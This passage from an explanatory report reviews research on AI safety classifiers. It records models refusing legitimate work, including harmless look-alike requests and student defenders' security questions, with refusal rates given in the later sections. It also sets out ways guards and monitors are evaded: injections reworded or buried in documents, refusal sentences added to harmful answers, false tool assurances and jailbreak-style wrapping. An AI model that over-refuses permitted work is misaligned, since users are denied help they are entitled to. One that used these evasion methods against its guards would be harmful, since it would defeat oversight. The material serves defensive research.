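Biswas measured confidence by averaging 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's score. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure. It was this high largely because a missed attack must score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.004, the average can't be lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this, but adds that the missed attacks had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds in most cases.

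These low scores limit the common safeguard of sending texts to a human or a stronger model when the detector is uncertain, because an attack with a score of 0.001 does not look uncertain. Resetting the threshold did not solve the problem for injections in documents either. When Biswas set it to flag 1% of harmless documents, the detectors still missed 68% to 100% of the attacks.

### How average calibration hides the misses

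A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often attacks occur. Among texts that score about 0.2, for example, about 20% should be attacks. The usual measure groups texts into bins by score and averages the mismatch across all of them:

pooled calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b, N is the total number of texts, conf_b is the average score in the bin, and acc_b is the share of texts in the bin that are attacks. Each text counts equally, so if a detector gives scores near zero to m attacks, they can add at most m/N to its calibration error. In a test of 10,000 texts with 50 attacks, missing every attack this way would add no more than 0.005.

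Biswas found an example in the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. Its pooled error on documents with harmful injections was 0.062, which would normally look good, but on the attacks alone its scores fell short of 1 by an average of 0.907. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so that gap could add only about 60/838 × 0.907, or 0.065, to the pooled error.

The second figure does not measure calibration in the usual sense, although Biswas describes the detector as badly miscalibrated on attacks. If 7% of texts are attacks and a detector gives every text a score of 0.07, it is perfectly calibrated, but its average gap on attacks is 0.93 because it can't tell attacks from harmless text. The gap also ignores the threshold. Prompt Guard 2 caught 78% of these attacks despite their low scores because its threshold was only 0.004. More importantly, the formula does show that a detector can have a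 low pooled error and still miss every attack, so its maker also needs to report the miss rate.

### Harmful wording and injected instructions

Biswas next tested whether the detectors were reacting to harmful wording or to the presence of an injected instruction. Each instruction either had harmful wording or looked harmless, and appeared either alone or inside a document. A harmless-looking instruction inside a document is still an injection if it diverts the model from the user's task. The table gives the average scores.

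| Detector | Wording | Alone | Inside a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Harmless-looking | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| ProtectAI v2 | Harmful | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | Harmless-looking | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | Harmful | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | Harmless-looking | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | Harmful | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector that recognised injections by their structure should give higher scores to instructions inside documents than to instructions that appear alone, but none of the three clearly did. Biswas concludes that the detectors rely on harmful content, but the table supports this only for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. When instructions appeared alone, ProtectAI v2 scored harmless-looking ones higher than harmful ones, and the wording made little difference to the smaller Prompt Guard 2's scores.

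For ProtectAI v2, the surrounding document affected the score much more than the wording did. To check whether length could explain this, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with equal amounts of coherent harmless text or meaningless padding. With 600 characters added, the average score was 0.007 in the coherent text and 0.600 in the padding. The coherent text therefore acted as a benign cue, much like the words that lowered scores in early spam filters. Biswas tested only the released detector, so the experiment can't show whether an attempt to reduce false alarms caused this effect.

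### Whether the missed attacks still work

Biswas also gave the injected documents to two small language models with no other protection. About 41% of the injections worked on one model and 43% on the other. For ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2, the injections the detector missed worked about as often as those it caught. Many of the missed injections therefore worked, although larger models with their own defences might have resisted more of them.

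In another test, rewriting injections to sound innocuous made the detectors miss more of them, but the share that worked on a language model fell from 38.5% to between 15.4% and 19.8%. An instruction that is less noticeable to a detector may also be less effective at redirecting the model. Malware padded with harmless data doesn't lose its effect in this way because its harmful code stays the same. A detector's miss rate on disguised injections can therefore considerably overstate how many would do harm.

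## Safety classifiers that read a refusal as proof of safety

Rewording a prompt injection to sound innocuous can make it less likely to work, but a reader can still follow usable instructions in a harmful AI answer when another sentence in it declines the request. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that adding a refusal can make guard models pass harmful answers they had previously flagged. The researchers link this to training data in which refusals are almost always harmless. That explanation is plausible, but comparing guard models that are already trained cannot confirm it.

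### Refusals in the training data

Guard models that check a language model's answers also receive the user's prompt. Some label each answer as a refusal or compliance, as well as harmful or harmless. To train a guard, developers need many harmful and harmless answers to harmful prompts. Language models with safety training are a convenient source of harmless answers because they usually refuse, and models without that training supply the harmful ones.

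To build WildGuardMix, the dataset for the safety classifier WildGuard, Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) sent synthetic prompts to several language models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the answers, and the researchers recategorised any that did not match the instruction. In a sample of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 95% of the refusal labels but only 82% of the labels for harmful answers.

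Rao and colleagues kept the two labels separate because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. If someone asks how to close a frozen computer program, a model may help or wrongly refuse, and either answer is harmless. For harmful prompts, however, the labels nearly coincide. Feng and colleagues counted how often each combination of labels occurs in WildGuardMix and in GR-Train, the training data of GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

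| Answers to harmful prompts | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled harmless, and only 114 of the 19,750 in GR-Train are labeled harmful. A guard that ignored the content and called every refusal harmless and every other answer harmful would be right 89% of the time on WildGuardMix and 93% on GR-Train. A naive Bayes filter trained on the GR-Train counts would give refusal a weight of ln(0.0055/0.874), or about −5.1. Guards are not naive Bayes filters, but their training rewards them for using the same association.

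The labels are reasonable, since a plain refusal is harmless. But the data lack answers that contain both a refusal and harmful content.

The counts may exaggerate the association, though, because each label describes a whole answer. If an answer declines and then helps anyway, annotators may well label it as compliance. WildGuardMix also includes answers that comply but add caveats or warnings. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write these because an early classifier mislabelled such answers. Some harmful answers in the data may therefore contain language typical of refusals.

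### Adding a refusal to harmful answers

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families. They added a short refusal to harmful answers and changed nothing else. The three refusals they used were based on common ones in WildGuardMix. They also tried three control sentences that refuse nothing: a neutral introduction, a general remark about safety and an unrelated fact. If any extra sentence could mislead a guard, the controls would work as well as the refusals.

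Their measure is the detection failure rate:

failure rate = (harmful answers flagged at first but passed with at least one of the three refusals) / (all harmful answers)

Answers that the guard originally missed count only in the denominator, so the rate cannot exceed the guard's original recall. The rate for the controls uses the same formula, so both kinds of sentence get three chances. The table shows the main results on WildGuard's test set, which has 282 harmful answers.

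| Guard | Training data | Recall, unaltered | Failures with refusals | Failures with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | Not disclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Not disclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
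| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Not disclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Not disclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The "B" figures give each guard's size in billions of parameters. WildGuard flagged 67.4% of the harmful answers at first. After the researchers added a refusal, it flagged only about 30%, whichever refusal they used. Its failure rate of 0.7% with the controls shows that extra text alone did not cause the drop.

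The two guards trained on Aegis2 data failed about 5% of the time, only slightly more often than with the controls. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers. Some refuse directly, while others explain the possible harm, offer different help or change the subject.

The weakness appeared on more than one test set and at more than one position in the answer. On the Aegis2 test set, the worst-case failure rate was 59.4% for WildGuard and 39.1% for the smaller Llama Guard 3.

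WildGuard seems to have responded to the meaning of a refusal and not just to single words. A fragment of one refusal caused it to fail on 4.6% of harmful answers and the complete sentence on 21.4%, while a fragment with no refusal in it had no effect. The guards also judged some altered answers harmless without classifying them as refusals. Among the five guards that give a separate verdict on refusal, between 19% and 66% of the changes from harmful to harmless came with a change from compliance to refusal, depending on the guard.

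Smaller guards generally failed more often. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard's failure rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher on average across test sets and positions.

This pattern may not extend to general-purpose language models that act as judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 such models which of two answers was safer. The answers were identical except for an added apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini preferred it by 76. Command R Plus was nearly neutral, while the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology. When the judges compared answers from two different models, which is closer to normal use, the apology shifted the result by at most 15 points. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier.

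Feng and colleagues added the refusals themselves. An attacker would have to control the model that writes the answers, or persuade it to include a refusal while still complying. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, think such persuasion is very likely to work on at least some models, but did not test it. The failure rates therefore show that the guards are weak, but not how often harmful answers get past them in use.

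### Did the training data cause the weakness?

The comparison between guards fits this explanation. The three guards trained on the audited data failed at least 10 percentage points more often with refusals than with controls, while the two Aegis2 guards failed less than 2 points more often. WildGuard, whose training data contain no refusals labelled harmful, had the highest failure rate. Adding more varied safe answers to the training data could plausibly help, because a guard that treats every answer without a refusal as harmful would then make more mistakes in training, which would push it to rely more on the content.

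But these guards also differ in their underlying language models, their training methods and the rest of their data. The two GuardReasoner models learned from the same data, yet the smaller one failed more often, so training data cannot be the only cause. Feng and colleagues give no count of refusals by label for Aegis2. The 5,200 added answers are all safe, so they don't provide the missing examples that combine refusal with harm.

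An association in the training data may also have no effect on a model's predictions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge how pairs of sentences relate. They identified ten superficial features that went with particular labels, then edited each feature out of examples while preserving the meaning. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the features and RoBERTa's on six. They also found that apologies and refusals tend to go with the preferred answer in the safety part of RewardBench2, a benchmark for models that score answers, but did not test whether any such model relies on this association.

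A direct test would train the same base model twice, as Shire and Kim did with injection detectors. One version would be trained on the existing data, and the other on that data plus harmful answers that contain refusals, matched with harmless ones. If only the first version then labeled harmful answers with refusals as safe, the data would be the cause. Feng and colleagues did not run this experiment.

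Even firmly linking the problem to the training data would not show that a correction for false alarms caused it. Rao and colleagues included refusals to cover the answers that language models give, not to fix a guard that had been flagging them. If anything, the Aegis2 guards are evidence against that explanation. They were the least affected, even though their data gained thousands of harmless examples, which is also how a maker might correct false alarms.

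### Switching off parts of the guard

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair seven of the guards without retraining them. They left out the two Aegis2 guards, which had little to repair. A guard's network has many small components, including attention heads, which move information between words, and neurons, which process it. The method learns an on-off switch for each component and leaves the network's weights unchanged. For most guards, it learned these switches from 300 cases in which an added refusal had changed a correct verdict, and 150 ordinary answers, half of them refusals.

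The switches define two versions of the guard. With the selected components off, the guard should reproduce its original verdicts on the ordinary answers. With only the selected components on, it should reproduce the mistaken verdicts. Training looks for switches that minimise:

10 × (errors of the first version) + (errors of the second version) + 10 × (share of components selected)

The last term keeps the selection small. The researchers then permanently turned off the selected components, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard. GuardReasoner needed a variant of this method because its written reasoning changes along with the verdict.

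The repair cut the average failure rate on WildGuard's test set from 16.4% to 3.4%, and WildGuard's own rate from 37.7% to 2.9%. It also worked on two other test sets and on refusals in positions its training had not covered. It helped the GuardReasoner models least, leaving them with failure rates of 11.7% and 8.5%.

The repaired guards were slightly worse at recognising real refusals. The five that report refusals recognised 96.9% of them on average, down from 98.9% before the repair. WildGuard had the largest drop, from 98.0% to 93.1%, which matters to developers who use it to measure how often a language model refuses.

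A second drawback is that the guards appear to flag more harmless answers. Average F1 for harmful answers barely changed, from 75.3% to 75.0%, and Feng and colleagues describe ordinary performance as broadly preserved. But average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, so F1 could stay level only if false alarms rose too. The published figures imply that the guards went from flagging 3.7% of harmless answers to 5.8%. The rate increased in all seven guards and more than doubled in both sizes of Llama Guard 3. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making the guards more likely to flag any answer, as a lower threshold would.

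The components that respond to refusals may also help to detect harm. When the method could switch off only neurons in WildGuard, it eliminated failures in the main test, but recall fell to 30.1%. Letting it choose from both heads and neurons avoided this loss.

### Code auditors that trust a tool's assurances

A refusal in an answer is in effect a statement that the answer is safe. Language models that check software for security flaws get more direct statements of this kind from static analysers, which examine source code without running it. An analyser might report that a program checks a value before using it. The language model could detect an error in that report by reading the code.

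Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models do this. They paired vulnerable C or C++ functions with their repaired versions, then asked language models to audit the same function with different notes from an analyser they had built. Some notes were true. Others gave a false assurance that a vulnerable function contained the check it was missing, or a false alarm that a repaired function lacked the check.

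Comparing false notes with true notes about the same operations isolates the effect of the falsehood. The whole study used 916 pairs and 16,572 audits, with 11 model configurations from four vendors.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of trust in the notes. A model that calls almost every function vulnerable cannot move much further in that direction, whatever an alarm claims. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each falsehood moved verdicts toward its own claim:

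assurance shift = P(safe, given false assurances) − P(safe, given true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable, given false alarms) − P(vulnerable, given true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The first shift uses vulnerable functions and the second uses repaired ones. If models followed both kinds of falsehood equally, the asymmetry would be zero.

Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they fixed their hypothesis and analysis before running seven new models. In those seven, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average. False alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6 points instead of raising it. The average asymmetry was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive in six of the seven models.

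False assurances significantly reduced detection of real vulnerabilities in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points, but not in the other three. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration. For DeepSeek's standard chat model, they raised accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. An asymmetry of 0.16 therefore does not mean that auditors missed 16% more flaws.

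The models' written answers suggest why. The DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%. Qwen-Plus, one of Alibaba's models, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and the assurances did not mislead it in the main test. In a later test on other functions, however, they lowered its detection rate by 11 points.

False assurances could be harder to refute than false alarms, since the auditor has to establish that a check is absent instead of finding one that is present. To test this, Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms, so it could usually spot a false assurance when told to look. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap, because among 57 pairs with both kinds of falsehood, the model refuted every false claim about 48 of the repaired functions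 but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

This separate check also worked as a defence. When the auditor saw which claims the code contradicted, its detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% on new functions, with no loss when the notes were true. The gain for Qwen-Plus was half as large and not statistically significant. Rewording the notes as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points at first, but a test on other functions found no significant gain. Removing the assurances altogether did not help with vulnerable functions, and it lowered recall by 10 points when the notes were true, so, as in spam filtering, the evidence that could mislead the detector was also useful to it.

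The cause here probably differs from the one proposed for the guards. Nobody trained these general-purpose models on the analyser's notes, and trusting a tool that is usually right is often sensible. The study used only fabricated false notes and gave the auditors short functions without the rest of the program, so it does not show how often real analysers mislead them. Liu and Gao also cite studies in which reassuring comments in the code misled such auditors, though one benchmark showed no significant effect.

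### Error messages and policy language

No published test appears to have measured whether error messages or policy language, on their own, make a detector more likely to pass harmful content. Prompt-injection detectors often flag harmless policy text, but this does not show whether such text could also hide an attack.

The closest evidence on policy language comes from Eiras and colleagues, who tested four guards on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. In one test, they added a refusal with a long explanation of safety and ethical boundaries, much like a content policy. The share of harmful answers that each guard missed changed as follows:

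| Guard | Unaltered | With refusal and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 100% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 4% | 8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 50% | 28% |

WildGuard rated every answer safe, including the harmful ones. When the explanation was much longer, the HarmBench classifier missed 94% of harmful answers. But the researchers never tested the explanation without the refusal, and WildGuard also failed often when Feng and colleagues added a short refusal with no explanation. The policy language or its length may have contributed, or the refusal may have caused most of the failures.

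Two other results suggest that official-sounding language alone has less effect. Feng and colleagues used a general remark about safety as one of their controls. By itself, it made guards miss at most 4.6% of harmful answers, and in five of the nine guards it was no more effective than the unrelated fact. However, the remark was only one sentence, not a policy. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added false citations of authoritative sources to answers. In comparisons between models, none of their 11 judges became significantly more favourable to these answers, and several became less favourable.

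There is even less evidence about error messages. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) had a language model rewrite prompt injections in seven styles, including error notices and policy citations, and used the results to train a detector. At one training setting, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 8.0% to 3.8%, while the AI agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.6% to 50.5%. The training combined all seven styles, so these figures cannot show whether error notices or policy citations hide an attack better than other rewordings.

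## Training on pairs with the same wording and different intent

The guards that wrongly treated refusals as proof of safety were trained on data in which refusals almost never appeared with harmful content. Developers can break this kind of association with matched pairs, two training examples that share a topic and wording but have opposite labels. Because the shared words appear under both labels, they can't predict the label, and the detector has to learn from what differs between the examples.

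Training on matched pairs has greatly reduced false alarms in several studies, usually with little loss of detection. But it corrects only for the features that the developers balanced. In one comparison, this training also made a model worse at resisting disguised harmful requests.

### How a pair removes a cue

The developer starts with a harmful request and identifies the words it shares with legitimate ones. The developer then writes a harmless twin that keeps the topic and those words but has a different purpose. For example, the twin of a request for help committing a fraud might be a question about how bank staff can recognise that fraud. Both requests go into the training data with opposite labels.

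In a naive Bayes classifier, a word that appears in 20% of harmful examples and 1% of harmless ones has a weight of ln(0.20/0.01), or about +3.0. If twins replace all the harmless examples, the word appears in 20% of both groups and its weight falls to zero. If twins replace only half of the harmless examples, the word appears in 10.5% of that group and its weight is still about +0.6.

The two texts in a pair must differ somewhere, because no detector can separate identical texts, and the detector will learn whatever that difference is. If the texts differ in what they ask for, such as working instructions instead of a general explanation, a harmful sender can't copy the harmless version without dropping the harmful request. A difference in who the writer claims to be is easy to fake, because the sender can copy the claim in one sentence.

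### How HaloGuard's developers build pairs

HaloGuard, a guard model from the company Astroware AI, screens requests before a language model answers them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two versions, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 1.23 million largely synthetic examples.

The developers began with written rules that divide harmful and harmless requests into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the rules list the words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate uses that a detector is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, those uses include forensic fire investigation and fire-science education. A language model then wrote each harmful request together with its harmless twin, imitating the style of real messages so that tone didn't give away the label.

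Each twin takes one of nine angles: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. For each twin, the developers specify a topic and four to six real references, such as laws, court cases or agencies. They forbid practical detail that would help someone cause harm.

They describe the pairing as exhaustive and one-to-one, but this seems to hold for subcategories, not individual examples. Their source data contain 155,769 harmless twins. If each had its own harmful partner, 311,538 examples would belong to a pair, but only 231,231 do.

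When the developers added other languages, they saw how easily the guard could learn to use an unbalanced feature as a shortcut. An early design included translations of only the harmful requests, and the guard flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather with near certainty. The developers then translated the harmless request in each pair as well.

### Scholars and defenders on both sides

The twins are written from the perspective of a defender or a scholar, so a guard could learn to use that perspective as a shortcut too. To prevent this, the developers apply the same wrappers to both sides of a pair, including role-play, claims of authorisation, and educational or research pretexts. Some harmful examples therefore have a scholarly framing, so a guard that accepted every request mentioning research would make mistakes in training.

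Adding a pretext equally often to harmful requests and their harmless twins doesn't balance a feature that was already unbalanced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the twins and none of the harmful requests have a scholarly framing, and developers add a research pretext to a random 10% of each group. The framing now appears in 91% of the twins and 10% of the harmful requests. Its naive Bayes weight is ln(0.10/0.91), or about −2.2, so it is still strong evidence of safety. To cancel this weight, the developers would have to add the framing to most of the harmful requests or remove it from most of the twins.

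HaloGuard's source data contain 74,419 examples with a pretext or similar wrapper and 623,336 plain ones, but the developers don't break down either figure by label, so the published counts don't show how unbalanced the data are. A guard that reads whole sentences may also learn to accept scholarly framing only when the request itself is harmless, as in the context-dependent correction in the worked example.

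*HaloGuard 1.0* reports no test of harmful requests rewritten to sound scholarly or defensive.

### HaloGuard's results on harmful and harmless requests

Across seven public tests, the smaller version averaged an F1 of 90.9 and the larger one 92.1, compared with 87.0 for the best other open guard. The smaller version flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The developers report conflicting figures for the larger version, with 4.7% false alarms and 7.7% misses in one table and 3.5% and 9.6% in another, so it is unclear whether the extra size mainly reduced misses or false alarms.

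The developers argue that most of the apparent misses are labelling mistakes in the tests. They reviewed 1,420 of the guard's errors and judged that 77% of the misses were harmless requests, such as one for a joke about men, while only 3% of the false alarms were harmful. With these corrections, the smaller version's miss rate falls to 3.1%. Some of the original labels look too strict, but the developers applied their own rules. They also reviewed only cases where the guard and the label disagreed, so they could not find harmful requests that both had wrongly treated as harmless.

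The developers did not compare HaloGuard with a version trained without the pairs, so these results do not show how much the pairs contributed. The developers' synthetic requests also imitated the style of several benchmarks' training data, which may have made the tests easier.

Results were worse in a separate test across languages. The smaller version flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in South Asian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, while missing 5.8% and 8.7% of the harmful requests, respectively. Even in English, it flagged 22.1% of harmless requests. Translating both halves of each pair therefore did not stop the guard from flagging too many harmless requests in some languages. The developers attribute this to the small amount of training data in those languages.

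### Separating an attack's request from its formatting

Researchers can balance two features by creating every combination of them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* did this after finding that the usual test for prompt-injection probes was too easy. Seven simple conversation statistics, such as length and number of messages so far, ranked an attack above a harmless example at least 96% of the time in familiar applications. The harmless examples came from other points in the attacked conversations, so a probe could succeed by learning when attacks usually occur.

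The researchers therefore added three new examples for each attack in one widely used format:

- A clean twin shows the same moment in the same task without the injection.
- A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice.
- A plain-text attack keeps the attacker's request but drops the formatting.

Together with the original attack, these cover all four combinations of request and formatting, and only the request matches the label. The table shows the share of each that the probes flagged at the default threshold, as a median across six language models. Both sets of probes used the same type of classifier, so the difference comes from the training data.

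| Test case | Familiar applications, before | Familiar applications, after | New applications, before | New applications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Plain-text attack | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

Each addition mainly removed the shortcut it targeted. In a further test on familiar applications, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on clean twins from 57% to 22%, but the probes still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%. Close matching also mattered, since adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the conversation cut false alarms on clean twins only to 45%.

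The improvement only partly extended to formats the pairs didn't use. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the retrained probes flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% in the format used for the pairs.

In new applications, the effect of retraining on detection depended on the threshold. The retrained probes gave lower scores overall, so at the default threshold they missed many more plain-text attacks than before. With a threshold set to flag 1% of normal traffic in the training applications, they caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the model, up from 69%. With the threshold set on the new application's own traffic instead, they caught 74%, down from 82%.

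### Pairs for models that refuse too much

Developers can also use such pairs to train a language model when to refuse. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeShortcut-Align* to correct models that had learned to refuse harmless requests containing sensitive words.

Their method first measures which words in a harmful request trigger the refusal. It hides one word or part of a word at a time and calculates how much this changes the probability of each token in the refusal:

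sensitivity = | average of [ln P(token | request with the word hidden) − ln P(token | full request)] |

A language model then writes a harmless request that contains up to 15 of the most influential words but has a purpose such as study or defence. The method also makes refusals depend less on the technical markers around a user's message.

To test for the shortcut, the researchers took 150 harmful requests and created a harmless twin for each. A model trained with standard reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, resisted 98.7% of the harmful requests but also refused 94.7% of the twins. A model trained with the new method resisted 98.0% of the harmful requests and refused 32.7% of the twins.

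The same method produced the twins for both training and testing, so this test may overstate the improvement. But the average refusal rate also fell from 74.3% to 31.0% on three collections of harmless requests written by other researchers.

Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of the twins without the rest of the method. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model under two kinds of training. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce example answers.

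| Measure | Fine-tuning, no twins | Fine-tuning, twins | Reinforcement learning, no twins | Reinforcement learning, twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 48.7% | 28.0% | 74.3% | 28.7% |
| Disguised harmful requests resisted, WildJailbreak | 84.8% | 76.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguised harmful requests resisted, StrongReject | 99.0% | 98.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Users' harmful requests resisted, WildChat | 86.8% | 82.7% | 99.7% | 96.5% |

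With fine-tuning, adding the twins made the model fail on 22 more of the 250 disguised requests from WildJailbreak. This is fairly direct evidence that correcting false alarms can let more disguised content through. It does not show that the disguise was the cause, because resistance to harmful requests from real users also fell, while resistance to the disguised requests from StrongReject barely changed. These results come from single training runs, so chance may also have played a part. When the researchers repeated fine-tuning three times on a smaller model, the full method lowered average resistance on WildJailbreak from 84.4% to 79.7%, but the results of individual runs overlapped.

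The choice of shared words had a larger effect than adding the twins did. When Liu and colleagues built the twins around randomly chosen words, resistance on WildJailbreak fell to 62.8%, and the model still refused 35.3% of harmless requests. They say that random selection made the twins less coherent. These twins may also have resembled the harmful requests less closely, which would have let the model recognise them by their tone or stated purpose and learn to trust those features.

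### The same wrapping around harmful and harmless requests

People who want a model to break its rules often wrap a request in a fictional scene or a false claim of authority. If only harmful requests in the training data have such wrapping, a detector may flag the wrapping itself. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a probe on harmful and harmless requests, with both kinds appearing with and without jailbreak-style wrappers, so that it would have to classify the request itself.

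They also tested how well such probes distinguish harmful from harmless requests when sentence structure and length match. On one model, a probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 99% of the time, while a classifier limited to surface features did so 54% of the time, close to chance. When the researchers left the hardest category of requests out of training, the probe's rate fell to 78%. Training on pairs seems to help less with kinds of harm that the pairs don't include.

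On that model, the detector still recognised harmful content after training on the wrapped examples. In a test with 100 harmful requests, an attacker adjusted each one to get past the defence, and the detector flagged all 100. The same kind of attack weakened the detector on a model with a different architecture.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found much weaker performance when they tested a range of monitors on reworded requests, using 15 language models. Their test set contained 1,712 harmful requests in altered language, persuasive arguments or jailbreak-style wrapping. It also contained 536 harmless requests, some in the same kind of wrapping and others with alarming words added.

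One of the monitors, Latent Guard, compares a model's internal activity on a request with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. On new requests from familiar sources, it ranked harmful ones above harmless ones at least 99.8% of the time. On the reworded requests, its median fell to 62%.

To compare the detectors fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the language model refused, a median of 4.5%. The table shows the median share of harmful reworded requests that each detector caught at that threshold.

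| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, reading at the end of the request | 23% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 24% |
| The language model's own refusal | 32% |
| Classifier based on sentence meaning | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading just before the answer | 44% |

Latent Guard did best when it read the model's activity just before the answer, but at that point it was mostly detecting that the model was about to refuse. A disguise that gets the model to comply is therefore likely to evade the monitor too. Part of Latent Guard's advantage also came from a refusal count that missed those phrased in unusual ways.

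When harmful and harmless requests had the same jailbreak-style wrapping, Latent Guard did little better than guessing. At its standard threshold, its miss rate and false-alarm rate totaled 78% to 96%, depending on the model, compared with 100% for random guessing and 50% for Llama Guard 3.

More varied training data helped with some rewordings. Probes trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, including harmless requests that sound alarming, no longer lost accuracy on persuasive arguments and were much better at accepting harmless requests with alarming words. But when Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only those alarming-sounding harmless requests, one of the probes flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping, while the language models refused 4%.

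The training examples in that study were not matched pairs with the same wrapping, so the result does not show that such pairs fail. It does suggest that balancing alarming words is not enough if the wrapping is not balanced too. The two requests in a pair can also be hard to tell apart from a model's internal activity. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schwarz in which probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones on the same topic only 59% to 69% of the time.

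### What a before-and-after test still has to cover

All five studies tested both harmful and harmless content, whereas Shire and Kim's test of hard negatives measured the two only through a combined score. But only DeShortcut-Align and the prompt-injection study trained comparable detectors with and without matched examples and reported the effect on both kinds of content. Neither tested harmful requests that used the particular framing of the new harmless examples. Without that test, a developer can't tell whether the detector has learned to recognise a harmless purpose or only the way those examples express it.

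Even a complete set of pairs can't help when a security researcher and a criminal use the same words to ask a model to find a flaw in the same program.

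## Defensive-security requests and the cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5

A security team that wants to fix a software flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may both ask a language model whether a program has a weakness or how a piece of malware works. The difference lies in who owns the system and who has authorised the work, and the code shows neither. Anyone can claim to be the owner or to have permission. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that the operators of an espionage campaign had posed as employees of a security company doing defensive tests, and that its model Claude had helped them with real intrusions.

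A developer who can't tell attackers from defenders by the wording of their requests can either distrust security requests in general, which obstructs defenders, or accept claims of good purpose, which helps attackers who lie. Anthropic took the first approach when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It has since blocked fewer requests and begun to verify who its users are.

### Refusals at a cyber-defence competition

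*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) measures how distrust hinders defenders, using 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were for legitimate defence, so each refusal was a false alarm.

The three models in the study, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. These figures count vague answers that avoided usable detail as refusals. The researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases.

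| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
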